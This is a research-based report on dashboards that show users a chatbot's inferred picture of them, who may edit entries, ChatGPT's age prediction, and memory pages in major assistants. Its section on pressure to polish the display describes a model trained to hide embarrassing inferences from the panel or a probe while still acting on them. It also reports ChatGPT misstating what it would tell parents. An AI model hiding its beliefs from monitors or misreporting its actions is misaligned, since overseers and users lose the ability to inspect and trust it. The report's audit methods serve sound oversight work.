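A developer should report the results for each attribute separately, since an average could hide an attribute, such as continent, that corrections hardly change. If correcting an attribute doesn't work, the panel can still show it, but without an edit button. When a correction fails for a particular user, the panel should keep showing the belief that the model's answers reveal rather than the value the user chose.

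## Showing the picture to users

Even if a panel passes every technical test, users might find it upsetting, never open it, or believe entries that are wrong. The direct evidence comes from a few small studies in which people saw what a chatbot could infer about them or controlled what it remembered. Older research on advertising profiles and fake settings covers some of what those studies don't.

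### A live panel beside the chat

TalkTuner puts the chat on the right of the screen and four entries on the left: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Every entry starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the panel shows the most probable value for each entry according to the probes, with a percentage, and users can open a menu to see the other values. They can also click an arrow to pin a value at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

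Chen and colleagues tested this with 11 women and 8 men, most of them students or researchers. All 19 had degrees, nine of them doctorates, and all had used chatbots before. Each asked for advice on an exercise plan, a trip, and an outfit for a friend's birthday party. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the panel added, and one with the panel and its controls.

After six turns of conversation, the panel's entries for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status. The probes had done much better on role-played conversations. The participants were so similar that a panel labeling everyone a college-educated adult woman would have been right about 86% of the time. All of them belonged in the top education group, and probably all in the "adult" group, which runs from 18 to 64.

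Some of the errors may have been in the chatbot's model of the user rather than in the panel's reading of it. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which an entry was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behavior. A panel helps most in these cases, since without it the man could only have guessed at the mistake from the suggestions.

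Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance. If the gap came entirely from the gender entry, that entry was right about 35 percentage points less often for women, as we would expect if the model or the probe assumes a man by default. Some of the women were frustrated, and one said she was a little offended by "how it feels to not be understood".

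Most participants liked the dashboard anyway. On a scale from 1 to 7, their wish to see the user model averaged 6.1 and their wish to use the controls averaged 6.0. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chatbot. Five described the inferences as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, some because the information might reach advertisers. One participant thought that if the picture was always there, it was better to see and adjust it than to have it hidden. The participants were trying something new in front of researchers, which tends to produce generous ratings.

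### How the panel changed trust

Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was right. Trusting it for that reason is understandable but risky, because a chatbot with the right age and gender for someone can still give them bad travel advice.

Trust often fell when participants used the controls to see how other people would be treated. Nearly half of them found biased answers. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when it classified them as men. A woman who got better answers when classified as a man said this made her sad and that the chatbot seemed to have "an extra filter over it".

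Exposing this kind of bias is a good reason to build a panel, and a loss of trust may be the right response. But comparing a pinned answer with the original can mislead, because pinning can overshoot. An answer pinned to "male" may differ from the one an ordinary man would get. A better way to look for bias is to compare an answer pinned to "male" with one pinned to "female", which a product could offer as a single button.

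### Inferences from people's own chats

A long chat history can reveal more personal information than four demographic labels. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool called the Reflective Layer to study how people react to these more personal inferences. Users upload their exported ChatGPT history. A language model extracts facts from their messages, draws inferences from those facts, and gives each inference a confidence score and a sensitivity score. For example, if someone had asked for help with an e-mail requesting sick leave, the tool might infer that they feel pressured to work while ill. Users can trace every inference back to the messages behind it.

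The tool shows what a model could infer from a history. As Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show what ChatGPT had inferred, or whether any of it had affected an answer, because a separate system produced the inferences afterward. Their results therefore show how people feel when they read such inferences, but not what a chatbot's activations held.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States spent about 15 minutes exploring the inferences about them and picked one that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. They then rated these six, along with the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One person had only one inference about relationships, so there were 215 ratings in all.

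The participants were more curious than distressed. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. On a questionnaire about their feelings afterward, "interested" averaged 4.3 and "upset" averaged 1.7. One compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

The discomfort had two main sources. Some inferences misrepresented the person. One participant had pasted a job description into the chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that participant. Another had brainstormed for a business class, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Other inferences were accurate but went further than people wanted or expected, such as one based on legal records relating to a participant's gender identity.

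Participants were much more likely to be uncomfortable with inaccurate inferences than with accurate ones. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate (65%), and with 15 of the 166 they rated as accurate (9%). But because most inferences were accurate, accurate ones still accounted for 15 of the 37 that made participants uncomfortable. An edit button would not help in those cases, since there is no mistake to correct. The person may want the system to forget the inference or stop using it.

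Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. Many participants were bothered more by not understanding how the system could have inferred something than by the inference itself.

### Who else sees the picture

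Monteiro and colleagues also asked how comfortable participants would be, from 1 to 5, if other parties used each inference.

| Inferences | AI provider, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Outside apps, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Participants were more comfortable with the provider using an inference about their relationships than with advertisers using one about their interests. Even the nine people with the strongest general privacy concerns gave the provider an average rating of 3.56. Several reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with advertisers or outside apps.

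The question paired each recipient with one use, so we can't tell whether people objected to advertisers having the information or to the ads. About half the participants didn't clearly distinguish outside apps from advertisers, and one asked what "third-party tools" meant. Participants' views on apps that act on their behalf may change as they get used to such apps.

A much larger survey suggests that the purpose of a profile affects how people feel about seeing it. Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, asked a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to open the page listing the interests and traits Facebook had assigned to them for advertisers. Of these users, 74% hadn't known the page existed. After seeing it, 59% said the list described them at least somewhat accurately, 27% said it didn't, and 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made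 it.

Among people who thought Facebook's list about them was inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable with it, but so were 48% of those who thought it was accurate. In the Reflective Layer study, only 9% of accurate inferences bothered people. The 48% and 9% aren't strictly comparable, because one counts people judging a whole list and the other counts single inferences. Still, a likely reason for the difference is that Facebook made its list to sell ads.

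Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced ads based on the context of conversations. A company that does this should expect users to respond less favorably to a panel showing the model's picture of them than TalkTuner's volunteers did, however well it designs the panel.

Facebook's labels were also ambiguous. Facebook gave 21% of users a "multicultural affinity", such as an interest in African American or Hispanic culture. Of these users, 39% said they did not belong to the group, but such a label can be right about someone's interests and wrong about their ethnicity. A chatbot's panel could cause the same confusion, so its labels should make clear whether they refer to an interest or an identity.

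### People who believe a wrong picture

Users can correct a mistake only if they recognize it. They will usually know if the picture shows the wrong age or gender, but they may be less sure whether it is right about their moods or personality.

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge on the page moved at random, but it was presented as an algorithm's judgment of how positive or negative their writing was. The participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing happy or sad words and were still convinced. When its reading seemed wrong, some made excuses for it, and one wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with."

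Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this is, and four of them were acquaintances helping the researchers refine the test. But other research has found something similar. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier system called KnowMe, which inferred people's personalities from their social media posts and let them correct the result. Users hesitated to change even descriptions they disagreed with, and some thought the system more credible than their own view of themselves.

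*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that people generally found made-up predictions about their own behavior convincing when they believed an AI had produced them. They rated predictions attributed to astrology 0.66 points lower for validity. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people found flattering predictions more believable than negative ones, whatever their supposed source. Users may therefore leave a wrong entry alone if it flatters them, so a low rate of corrections would be poor evidence that a panel is accurate.

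Explaining how a system works doesn't reliably solve this. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a working emotion detector and found that transparency made some people think it was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

The danger seems greatest for entries that nobody can check. Some tutoring software shows students its estimate of what they know, a display called an open learner model. A student who doubts the estimate can check it by trying another exercise. Someone whose panel shows "perfectionist" has no similar way to check, and may start to see themselves that way. TalkTuner's four attributes are much safer in this respect than the psychological traits in the Reflective Layer.

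### Controls that do nothing

People can also be wrong about whether a control works. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but showed them at random. With the slider, satisfaction with the feed was about one point higher on a 7-point scale than without one, and participants easily found explanations for posts that didn't fit the setting.

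Vaccaro later helped run a larger version of the test, and the effect nearly disappeared. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, designed to be closer to the original, also found a small effect.

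The result is weak partly because only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The working slider's effect was no larger, although both estimates are uncertain. So a fake control probably won't make users much happier, but asking people whether they feel in control is also a poor way to test whether a control works.

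Participants in the TalkTuner study reported a greater sense of control. They could also see the answers change when they pinned an entry, which is better evidence of control than a feeling. To learn how much the controls added beyond a random push, Chen and colleagues could have given some participants fake controls that pushed the model in random directions, and told them afterward.

### Memory controls people can find

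In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried setting the rules before a conversation begins instead of asking users to remove information afterward. They first collected 179 cases from 146 people who had told an AI something they later wanted it to forget, and sorted the information into 15 categories. These include standard categories, such as health and finances, and some that get less attention in the usual lists of sensitive data, such as a negative self-image or a conflict with a colleague.

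The Fence system lets users choose which categories to protect, with all 15 selected by default. A small language model checks each message. If it detects a protected category, the whole conversation stays out of the chatbot's memory and disappears after 24 hours unless the user decides otherwise. A banner above the message box names the categories and explains what will happen.

Fifteen people compared Fence with an ordinary memory page, using an invented scenario similar to something they had once regretted sharing. With the ordinary version, the participants had been told to assume they didn't want the information kept, but only three found the memory page without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

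With Fence, the median rating for understanding what the system would remember rose from 3.5 to 4.5, and the rating for trust rose from 3 to 4. Fence also scored higher for usability. Mental effort did not fall significantly, perhaps because users now had categories to choose and decisions to review.

The trust ratings reflect a first session, in which people saw the banner but had little chance to find out what the system missed. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the model that Fence uses detected 82% of the sensitive categories human reviewers had identified, and 68% of its detections were right. Some private information would therefore get into memory without a banner. Some participants wanted to check what the AI remembered, for instance by asking it in a new chat.

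Others thought protecting a whole conversation was too broad. One pointed out that a long chat may contain months of unrelated material, and that a novelist would want the AI to remember a character's traumatic past. Both problems would also affect a panel that blocks or hides entries by category.

### What to show, and how

No study has tested the main design choices against each other, so the evidence for each is indirect.

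The display should separate facts that users have stated from the model's inferences. Many of the errors in the Reflective Layer study began when the tool treated pasted text or a class assignment as something the user had said about themselves. If "works in a hospital" appears under "things you told the chatbot" and the user never said it, the source of the mistake is obvious. Separating them is easy for text in memory but harder for activations, because a probe gives the same kind of reading whether the user stated an attribute or only hinted at it. A developer would have to search the conversation for a statement.

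The panel should also let users see the messages behind an inference. Reflective Layer participants used these to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up, and then decide whether to correct the inference or restrict its use. A probe doesn't supply these messages, but a developer could remove each message in turn and see how much the reading changes. Suppose a probe gives an 80% probability of high income, which drops to 45% without the message about a Rolls-Royce. The panel could then show that message as the main reason. Asking a language model to find supporting messages would be simpler, but it might pick messages that sound plausible but didn't affect the inference.

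Weakly supported entries should stay "unknown", and the rest need some sign of confidence. TalkTuner shows a percentage, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether users understood it. They compare their dashboard with early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel left. But a driver soon finds out if the gauge is wrong, while a user may not find out that the dashboard is. People made excuses for a random mood meter, which suggests that users may not discount a weak guess enough, even with a low percentage beside it.

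Whether to show sensitive entries by default is the hardest choice. An inference about persevering under strain upset one Reflective Layer participant and brought back memories of caring for someone while taking demanding courses. A TalkTuner participant thought someone with little money might find having to mark their own status as "low" uncomfortable. Other people may also see the screen. But if sensitive entries are hidden in a settings page, most users will probably never find them, as happened with Facebook's list and the ordinary memory page.

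A reasonable compromise is to show a label, such as "one inference about health", and reveal the entry when the user clicks. The label gives people some warning, which should help if surprise is part of what makes an inference feel creepy. Unlike a blank panel, it also lets users know that the entry exists. Users should be able to choose which entries are hidden behind a label, because they disagree about what is sensitive. For example, a Fence participant wanted the AI to remember their professional background, while others might be secretly looking for a new job.

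Some designers would never show users certain entries. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes an AI companion that stores only memories the user has confirmed, but reports possible signs of vulnerability to researchers and not to the user. These signs can still make the companion slow down or contact the person less often. The aim is to avoid sounding like a clinician, but the user may notice the change with no way to find out why. The pilot can't settle whether this works, since it had two participants, one of them Verì, and none of the safety problems on its checklist came up.

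The controls for correcting an entry should be next to it. Five TalkTuner participants compared the controls with writing a longer prompt and preferred the controls because they were simpler. But seven of the 15 people in the Fence study asked the chatbot to forget information, so a product should also accept corrections in the chat and show the result on the panel. Because some people are reluctant to overrule a machine's assessment of them, the panel could show the question "Is this right?" instead of leaving it to them to object.

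### Long-term use and rare harms

The TalkTuner, Reflective Layer and Fence studies each measured reactions in a single session. Nobody knows whether people keep looking at a panel after the novelty wears off, correct it less often, or start to write differently because of it. One TalkTuner participant said the dashboard made them analyze how they were speaking, and a Fence participant used the list of categories to think about what to be more careful with. This self-monitoring could be healthy caution, or it could stop someone from asking about a medical problem.

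In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who used an AI companion for two weeks, though they did not test a panel. The companion estimated participants' emotions and remembered earlier conversations, and participants completed 1,093 sessions. Some complained that it forgot their corrections, which a single session could not have revealed. Whether people felt understood had little to do with how accurately the companion estimated their emotions, so asking users whether they feel understood would be a poor test of a panel's accuracy.

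The samples are also too small to detect rare harms. If a panel seriously upset one user in 100, a study with 19 participants would have an 83% chance of including none of them. Even the 52 participants in the three main studies would more likely than not include none. The volunteers were mostly experienced users of AI, and people who dread seeing such a picture probably wouldn't sign up.

A company could answer these questions by randomly giving users no panel, a panel they can only read, or a panel with controls, and following them for several months. If 5% of users without a panel felt worried about the chatbot's picture of them, the company would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. The company should also count how often people correct entries, how often they leave wrong ones alone, and whether they stop raising sensitive topics. People who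 turn the panel off should stay in the analysis, because they may be the ones it upset.

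## Deciding which entries a user may change

A panel can show an entry without letting the user change it. Users have a strong claim to see any guess that affects the answers they get. Their claim to change it is strongest when they have better evidence than the model and nothing to gain from a false correction, and weakest when a false correction could hurt someone else.

### Sorting the entries

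The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues used are a good test because only five are demographic. The other eight describe how someone thinks, feels and deals with the AI, for example whether they want the truth, confirmation of their beliefs, or help persuading others. The table sorts all 13 and adds age.

| Entry | Who has the better evidence | Who suffers if the user's version is false | Suggested permission |
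|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, continent, education, income, political orientation | The user | Usually nobody | Edit freely |
| Trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, preferred kind of evidence | Usually the user | Usually nobody, unless the edit also changes what the model refuses | Edit freely, after testing |
| Emotional state, complexity of reasoning, truth-seeking, interaction style | Either may be wrong | Mostly the user, through worse advice | Annotate |
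| Intent (benign or adversarial) | The user, who may have a motive to lie | The targets of a harmful request | Contest with evidence |
| Age | The user, who may have a motive to lie | Children, including the user | Contest with evidence |

Whether a user may change an entry should depend on how the product uses it. Users should usually be able to change demographic entries, because someone who changes "male" to "female" is almost certainly right, and a false change would hardly matter to anyone else. But if a company gave discounts to users listed as low-income, people would have a reason to misstate their income, and the company would need proof.

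Entries about emotional state are harder to decide on, because either the model or the user may be wrong. A model may mistake excitement for anger when someone types in capital letters, but a person who writes at three in the morning that they are fine may not be. People are also poor judges of whether they are seeking the truth, since few people who want confirmation would describe themselves that way. If users can add a note beside the model's entry, such as "I'm not angry, I just type like this", the model can weigh both views.

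Some of these disputes disappear if the panel lets users set preferences instead of showing them descriptions of themselves. Many people would object to the label "simple reasoning" but would happily choose "explain this more simply".

Holmov and colleagues found that refusals depend partly on the intent a model infers, so letting users freely edit that entry would weaken a safeguard. Locking it may not be enough, because steering other entries, such as trust in AI, would probably shift the inferred intent too. A developer should check how changing these other entries affects refusals before letting users edit them.

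Even if users can only see the intent entry, someone who wanted help with a crime could watch a live reading and reword the request until the entry changed from "adversarial" to "benign". But if the company hides the entry, innocent users can't find out why the model refused their requests. A reasonable compromise is to hide the live reading but, after a refusal, tell users that their apparent intent was the reason and invite them to explain.

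### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already has rules for the age entry. In January 2026, OpenAI announced the rollout of a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in November, the model may use general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses ChatGPT, and how long the account has existed. The January announcement also lists the user's stated age. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change later, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for months.

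Users the system classifies as minors get ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes extra protections around self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content, and reminders to take breaks and to work through homework step by step. ChatGPT also limits romantic and violent roleplay for them, and OpenAI promises not to show them ads.

If ChatGPT's age-prediction system moves an adult to the teen version, they get an e-mail and a prompt to verify their age. The settings page shows the account's age category but doesn't let the user edit it. To change it, the user verifies their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona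 confirms that someone is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. Users can also object by e-mail to the use of their data for age prediction.

The January announcement promised misjudged adults a "fast, simple way" to restore full access. By November, the help page said that verification was not available on every account, although adults whom a new prediction had moved could still verify at any time.

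If OpenAI's system mistakes a teenager for an adult, a parent can't correct the error, because OpenAI lets only the account holder verify their age. The parent has to persuade the teenager to do it, and the teenager may prefer to be treated as an adult.

### How often the system gets age wrong

The only public error rate seems to be second-hand. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeats the figure from the same report, so it adds no independent support.

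When the teen version launched in August, Torney and Radesky listed the detection of teenagers who give a false age among the unknowns in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Their organization, Common Sense Media, then tested it for *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved an account to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

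The replies did acknowledge the user's age. Fowler (2026) quotes one in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

The test covered only a few accounts for a week, and the system may need longer to overrule a stated age. But the test shows that a product can hold two ages for the same person. The chatbot answered as if the user were 13, while the account category, which decides the protections, remained "adult". A panel should show both ages. If it showed only "13", parents might think the protections were on, which is the false reassurance that Common Sense Media worries about.

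There seems to be no public figure for how often the system makes the opposite error and takes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system treats users as minors when it is unsure of their age, and that some paying adults ended up in the teen version. Many objected more to the remedy than to the mistake. One called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints don't show how many adults are affected.

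An "I'm an adult" button would let adults wrongly flagged as minors skip the selfie, but minors could press it too. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, and Engadget puts the number of teenagers among them at around 100 million. Suppose age prediction catches 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 million adults (the 2% is invented for this example). The teen version would then contain 18 million adults who should be able to leave and 88 million minors who could leave the same way.

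The rule could be looser for users who say they are teenagers. A 13-year-old has an obvious motive to claim to be 25, but few 25-year-olds would claim to be 13, so a product could let anyone switch to the teen version with one click and ask for evidence only when they want to leave. Some adults might switch to avoid ads, and a malicious partner with access to someone's phone could switch their account and force them to show ID. These problems seem smaller than keeping a child in the adult version after they have stated their age. Fowler wants OpenAI to detect teenagers much faster or to check ages more strictly before giving access. Stricter checks would require many more adults to provide a selfie or an ID.

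### The case for free editing

The model's picture is about the user and affects the answers they get. If someone wants a chatbot to treat them as a woman, a beginner or a conservative, a company has little apparent reason to refuse. The entry is also only a guess. A doctor who refuses to amend a note can cite an examination, but a model's only evidence may be what tends to be true of people who write like the user.

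This argument is convincing for most entries. But a weak guess should be replaced only when there is better evidence, and a user's word is poor evidence when they have a motive to lie. An entry also isn't purely the user's business when it affects whether a stranger gets hurt.

Steering a model's activations gives users more control than making a claim in the chat, though supporters of free editing can reply that users can already say anything there without proof. When a user types that they are a 40-year-old nurse, the model's estimate of their age can still depend on the rest of the conversation. If the user then asks how to get out of gym class, which suggests that they are still in school, the model can lower that estimate. An edit that steers the activations changes the estimate directly, whatever else the user has written.

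A product can avoid this problem by treating edits to sensitive entries as statements from the user. When a user changes their age to 40, the product would add "the user says they are 40" to the context and leave the model's activations unchanged. The edit would have the same influence as typing that sentence, and the model could still treat the claim as possibly false.

### The case against

Besides weakening safeguards, free editing can make answers worse for the user who makes the edits. Someone who sets their reasoning to "sophisticated" and their aim to "truth-seeking" might get praise for weak arguments. Adults can reasonably ask for flattery, and can already do so in the chat, but a setting stays in effect after they forget about it. A user who chose encouragement on a bad day might still be getting it months later, when they ask whether to quit their job. Such edits should probably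 expire unless the user renews them.

Deleting an entry can also remove information the model needs. In one Common Sense Media test, a tester using a 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then told ChatGPT to forget it because it was a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media considers this a breach of OpenAI's rule against helping minors hide symptoms from caregivers.

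That seems a little harsh, because parents can't read a teenager's conversations anyway. The deletion matters more for the next conversation, which the model would start without a reason to be careful. For a child, it would be safer to keep the disclosure and note that the user later called it a joke. An adult has a much stronger claim to have such a disclosure deleted.

### Entries that other people see

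An entry can do harm if the wrong person reads it. A partner who picks up an unlocked phone might see "sad" or a political label, and an employer who looks over someone's shoulder might see "skeptical of AI". The user could overwrite the entry, but so could anyone else holding the phone. Annotations can make the exposure worse, because a note that reads "I am not pregnant" reveals what the model had guessed.

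ChatGPT already passes some inferences about teenagers to their parents. If a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent of signs of suicide risk, self-harm or disordered eating. Common Sense Media's testers received four such notices in weeks of testing. They received none on more than a dozen new accounts, but OpenAI said alerts start working only about three hours after linking, and some of those accounts were not yet that old. On one linked account, ChatGPT told the tester it wouldn't contact parents, even though notifications were on.

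A teenager in danger may need a parent to know, but another may have good reason to fear a parent finding out. Whatever a company decides about telling parents, the panel should list everyone who can see an entry or receive an alert based on it. The panel should also require a password to open, as banking apps do.

Some users would rather restrict an entry than edit it. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, some participants were comfortable with the system holding an accurate inference but wanted to limit who else could use it. Others did not want the system to make certain inferences at all. A product therefore needs controls for sharing an entry and for switching it off, in addition to any control for editing it.

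### Four settings compared

| Setting | What the user can do | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| View only | Read the entry | Entries that no available correction reliably changes | A wrong entry stays wrong |
| Contest with evidence | Request a change and supply proof | Age, intent | Takes effort and may expose more personal data |
| Annotate | Add their own account beside the model's | Emotional state, reasoning, interaction style | Has no effect if the model ignores the note |
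| Edit freely | Replace the value at once | Gender, education, political orientation | Nothing stops a false entry |

Letting users see an entry but not change it is better than hiding it, because a user who knows that the model has classed them as a beginner can at least give its answers less weight. But keeping an important entry view-only permanently is hard to justify.

A company that asks for evidence should ask for as little as possible. Common Sense Media found no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, so OpenAI seems to need to know only whether a user is an adult. A teenager's date of birth is still useful, because OpenAI can then move the account to the adult version when the user turns 18. For an adult, a yes or no from Persona would be enough. Intent is harder to prove, though a security researcher could perhaps verify their employer or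 professional role.

An annotation works like a statement of disagreement in a medical record, except that a developer can make sure the model's input includes it. The annotation may still have no effect on the model's answers, so the developer should compare answers with and without it.

Free editing gives users the most control, but they may not always want it. Mabbott and Bull, in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, showed students a tutoring program's estimate of what they knew. The students could edit it directly, try to persuade the program to change it, or negotiate. Many were less comfortable with direct control than with letting the program make the final decision. Letting the program decide makes sense for knowledge, because it can test a student's claim with a few questions. A chatbot can't test a user's claim about their gender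 this way, and few people would want to negotiate over it.

For entries that are hard to place, a simple calculation may help. Let *q* be the share of requested changes that are correct, *G* the benefit of a correct change and *H* the harm from a false one. Free editing does more good than harm if

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*H*

Suppose 95% of changes to the education entry are correct, and a false change does as much harm as a correct one does good. The benefit is 0.95 and the harm 0.05, so free editing does far more good than harm. Now suppose that only 60% of the people who claim to be adults are adults, and that a false claim does ten times as much harm as a true one does good. The benefit is 0.6 and the harm 4. If an evidence check accepts 90% of the adults and 3% of the minors, the benefit falls slightly to 0.54, but the harm falls to 0.12.

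Setting the value of *H* is a moral judgment, which the company should be ready to defend. *q* depends partly on the rule, because an edit button that requires no proof will attract more false claims than a form that requires ID.

### Pressure to polish the display

Once users can see their entries, a company has a reason to make the entries look better. Clinicians softened some of their wording after patients gained access to their notes. A developer could go further and train a model to show fewer embarrassing guesses in the panel without changing its answers. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has done this with a user model.

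A company could end up favoring a flattering panel without acting in bad faith. It might test two versions of a model and release the one that drew fewer complaints and corrections. Because people tend to leave flattering entries alone, that could easily be the version with the more flattering panel rather than the more accurate one.

If the panel asks the model about the user, training could teach the model to answer "unknown" to a question about income while still recommending cheaper hotels. Holmov and colleagues warn that stopping a model from stating a belief about a user may not remove the belief's influence and may make it harder to inspect. If the panel uses a probe, training the model to lower the probe's readings could move the information into a form that the probe misses but the model still uses.

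An auditor can look for this by comparing the panel with the model's behavior before and after an update. Suppose the auditor has 200 pairs of conversations that differ only in cues about money. Before the update, the panel shows "low income" in 60% of the conversations with cues of poverty, and the model recommends hotels that cost $70 less a night than in the matching conversations. After the update, the panel shows "low income" in only 10%, but the price gap is still $68. The update changed the panel but barely changed how the model treats these users. If the gap had fallen to $10, the model's behavior would have changed too.

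The auditor could then train a new probe on the updated model, using its revealed beliefs as labels. If the new probe detects "low income" where the panel's probe doesn't, the panel is missing information that the model still holds. This wouldn't prove that anyone hid it, because any update can make an old probe less accurate. The auditor would need to check the training records to see whether the company had used the panel's readings, or users' complaints about them, to train the model.

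A company that wants users to trust its panel should keep the panel's readings out of training. It should also let an outside group write the test conversations and keep them secret, because a company that knew them could train the model to pass. Outsiders could run the hotel comparison on any product that shows its users a panel, since it requires no access to activations.

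## What current products and laws let users see and correct

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a page where users can read and change what the product remembers about them. The companies' help pages don't describe a way to see or change the inferences about a user in the model's activations. The closest thing is the age category in ChatGPT's settings, which comes from a separate prediction system.

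Monteiro and colleagues treat a memory as a fact extracted from what the user wrote, and an inference as a further conclusion the user never stated. Memory pages mostly contain extracted facts, although a model that writes its own notes can add inferences to them.

### Memory pages in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes a memory summary that users can correct by typing in a text field or highlighting a passage. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources under an answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

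The "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the original. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any file or connected app that also contains it. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

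OpenAI uses a background process it calls "dreaming" to pick out useful information from a user's chat history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI's own score for how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. At that score, ChatGPT may still give some answers that don't follow a preference, even one the user has corrected.

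Claude's page seems more complete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that users can see everything Claude remembers as a list of short files, one per topic, and read, edit or delete each one. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. If users turn these on, a notice appears each time Claude saves information about one. Claude never stores some other information, such as criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

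These limits apply only to what Claude writes down, so Claude may have guessed a user's political views even if the page doesn't mention politics.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memories made from a chat now remain after the user deletes that chat, whereas the older version of the feature removed them. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, and users control this with a separate switch. The searches appear in the conversation, with links to the chats Claude used.

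Google added a similar page to Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a summary sorted into categories such as background, relationships and work, with a history of changes. Officially, only adults in the United States with a paid plan can use it, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) tested a correction by telling Gemini to remove the fact that the user had two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained that the user had changed something about cats. If someone had instead removed the fact that they were pregnant, a similar trace would reveal much of what they wanted to hide.

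| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users see | A summary or a list of saved memories, depending on the account | A list of topics, each with its own text | A summary sorted into categories |
| How they correct it | Edit the text or tell ChatGPT | Edit a topic or tell Claude | Edit the text or type a request |
| What may shape answers without appearing on the page | Details the summary omits, past chats, files and connected apps | Past chats that Claude searches | Past chats and connected Google apps |
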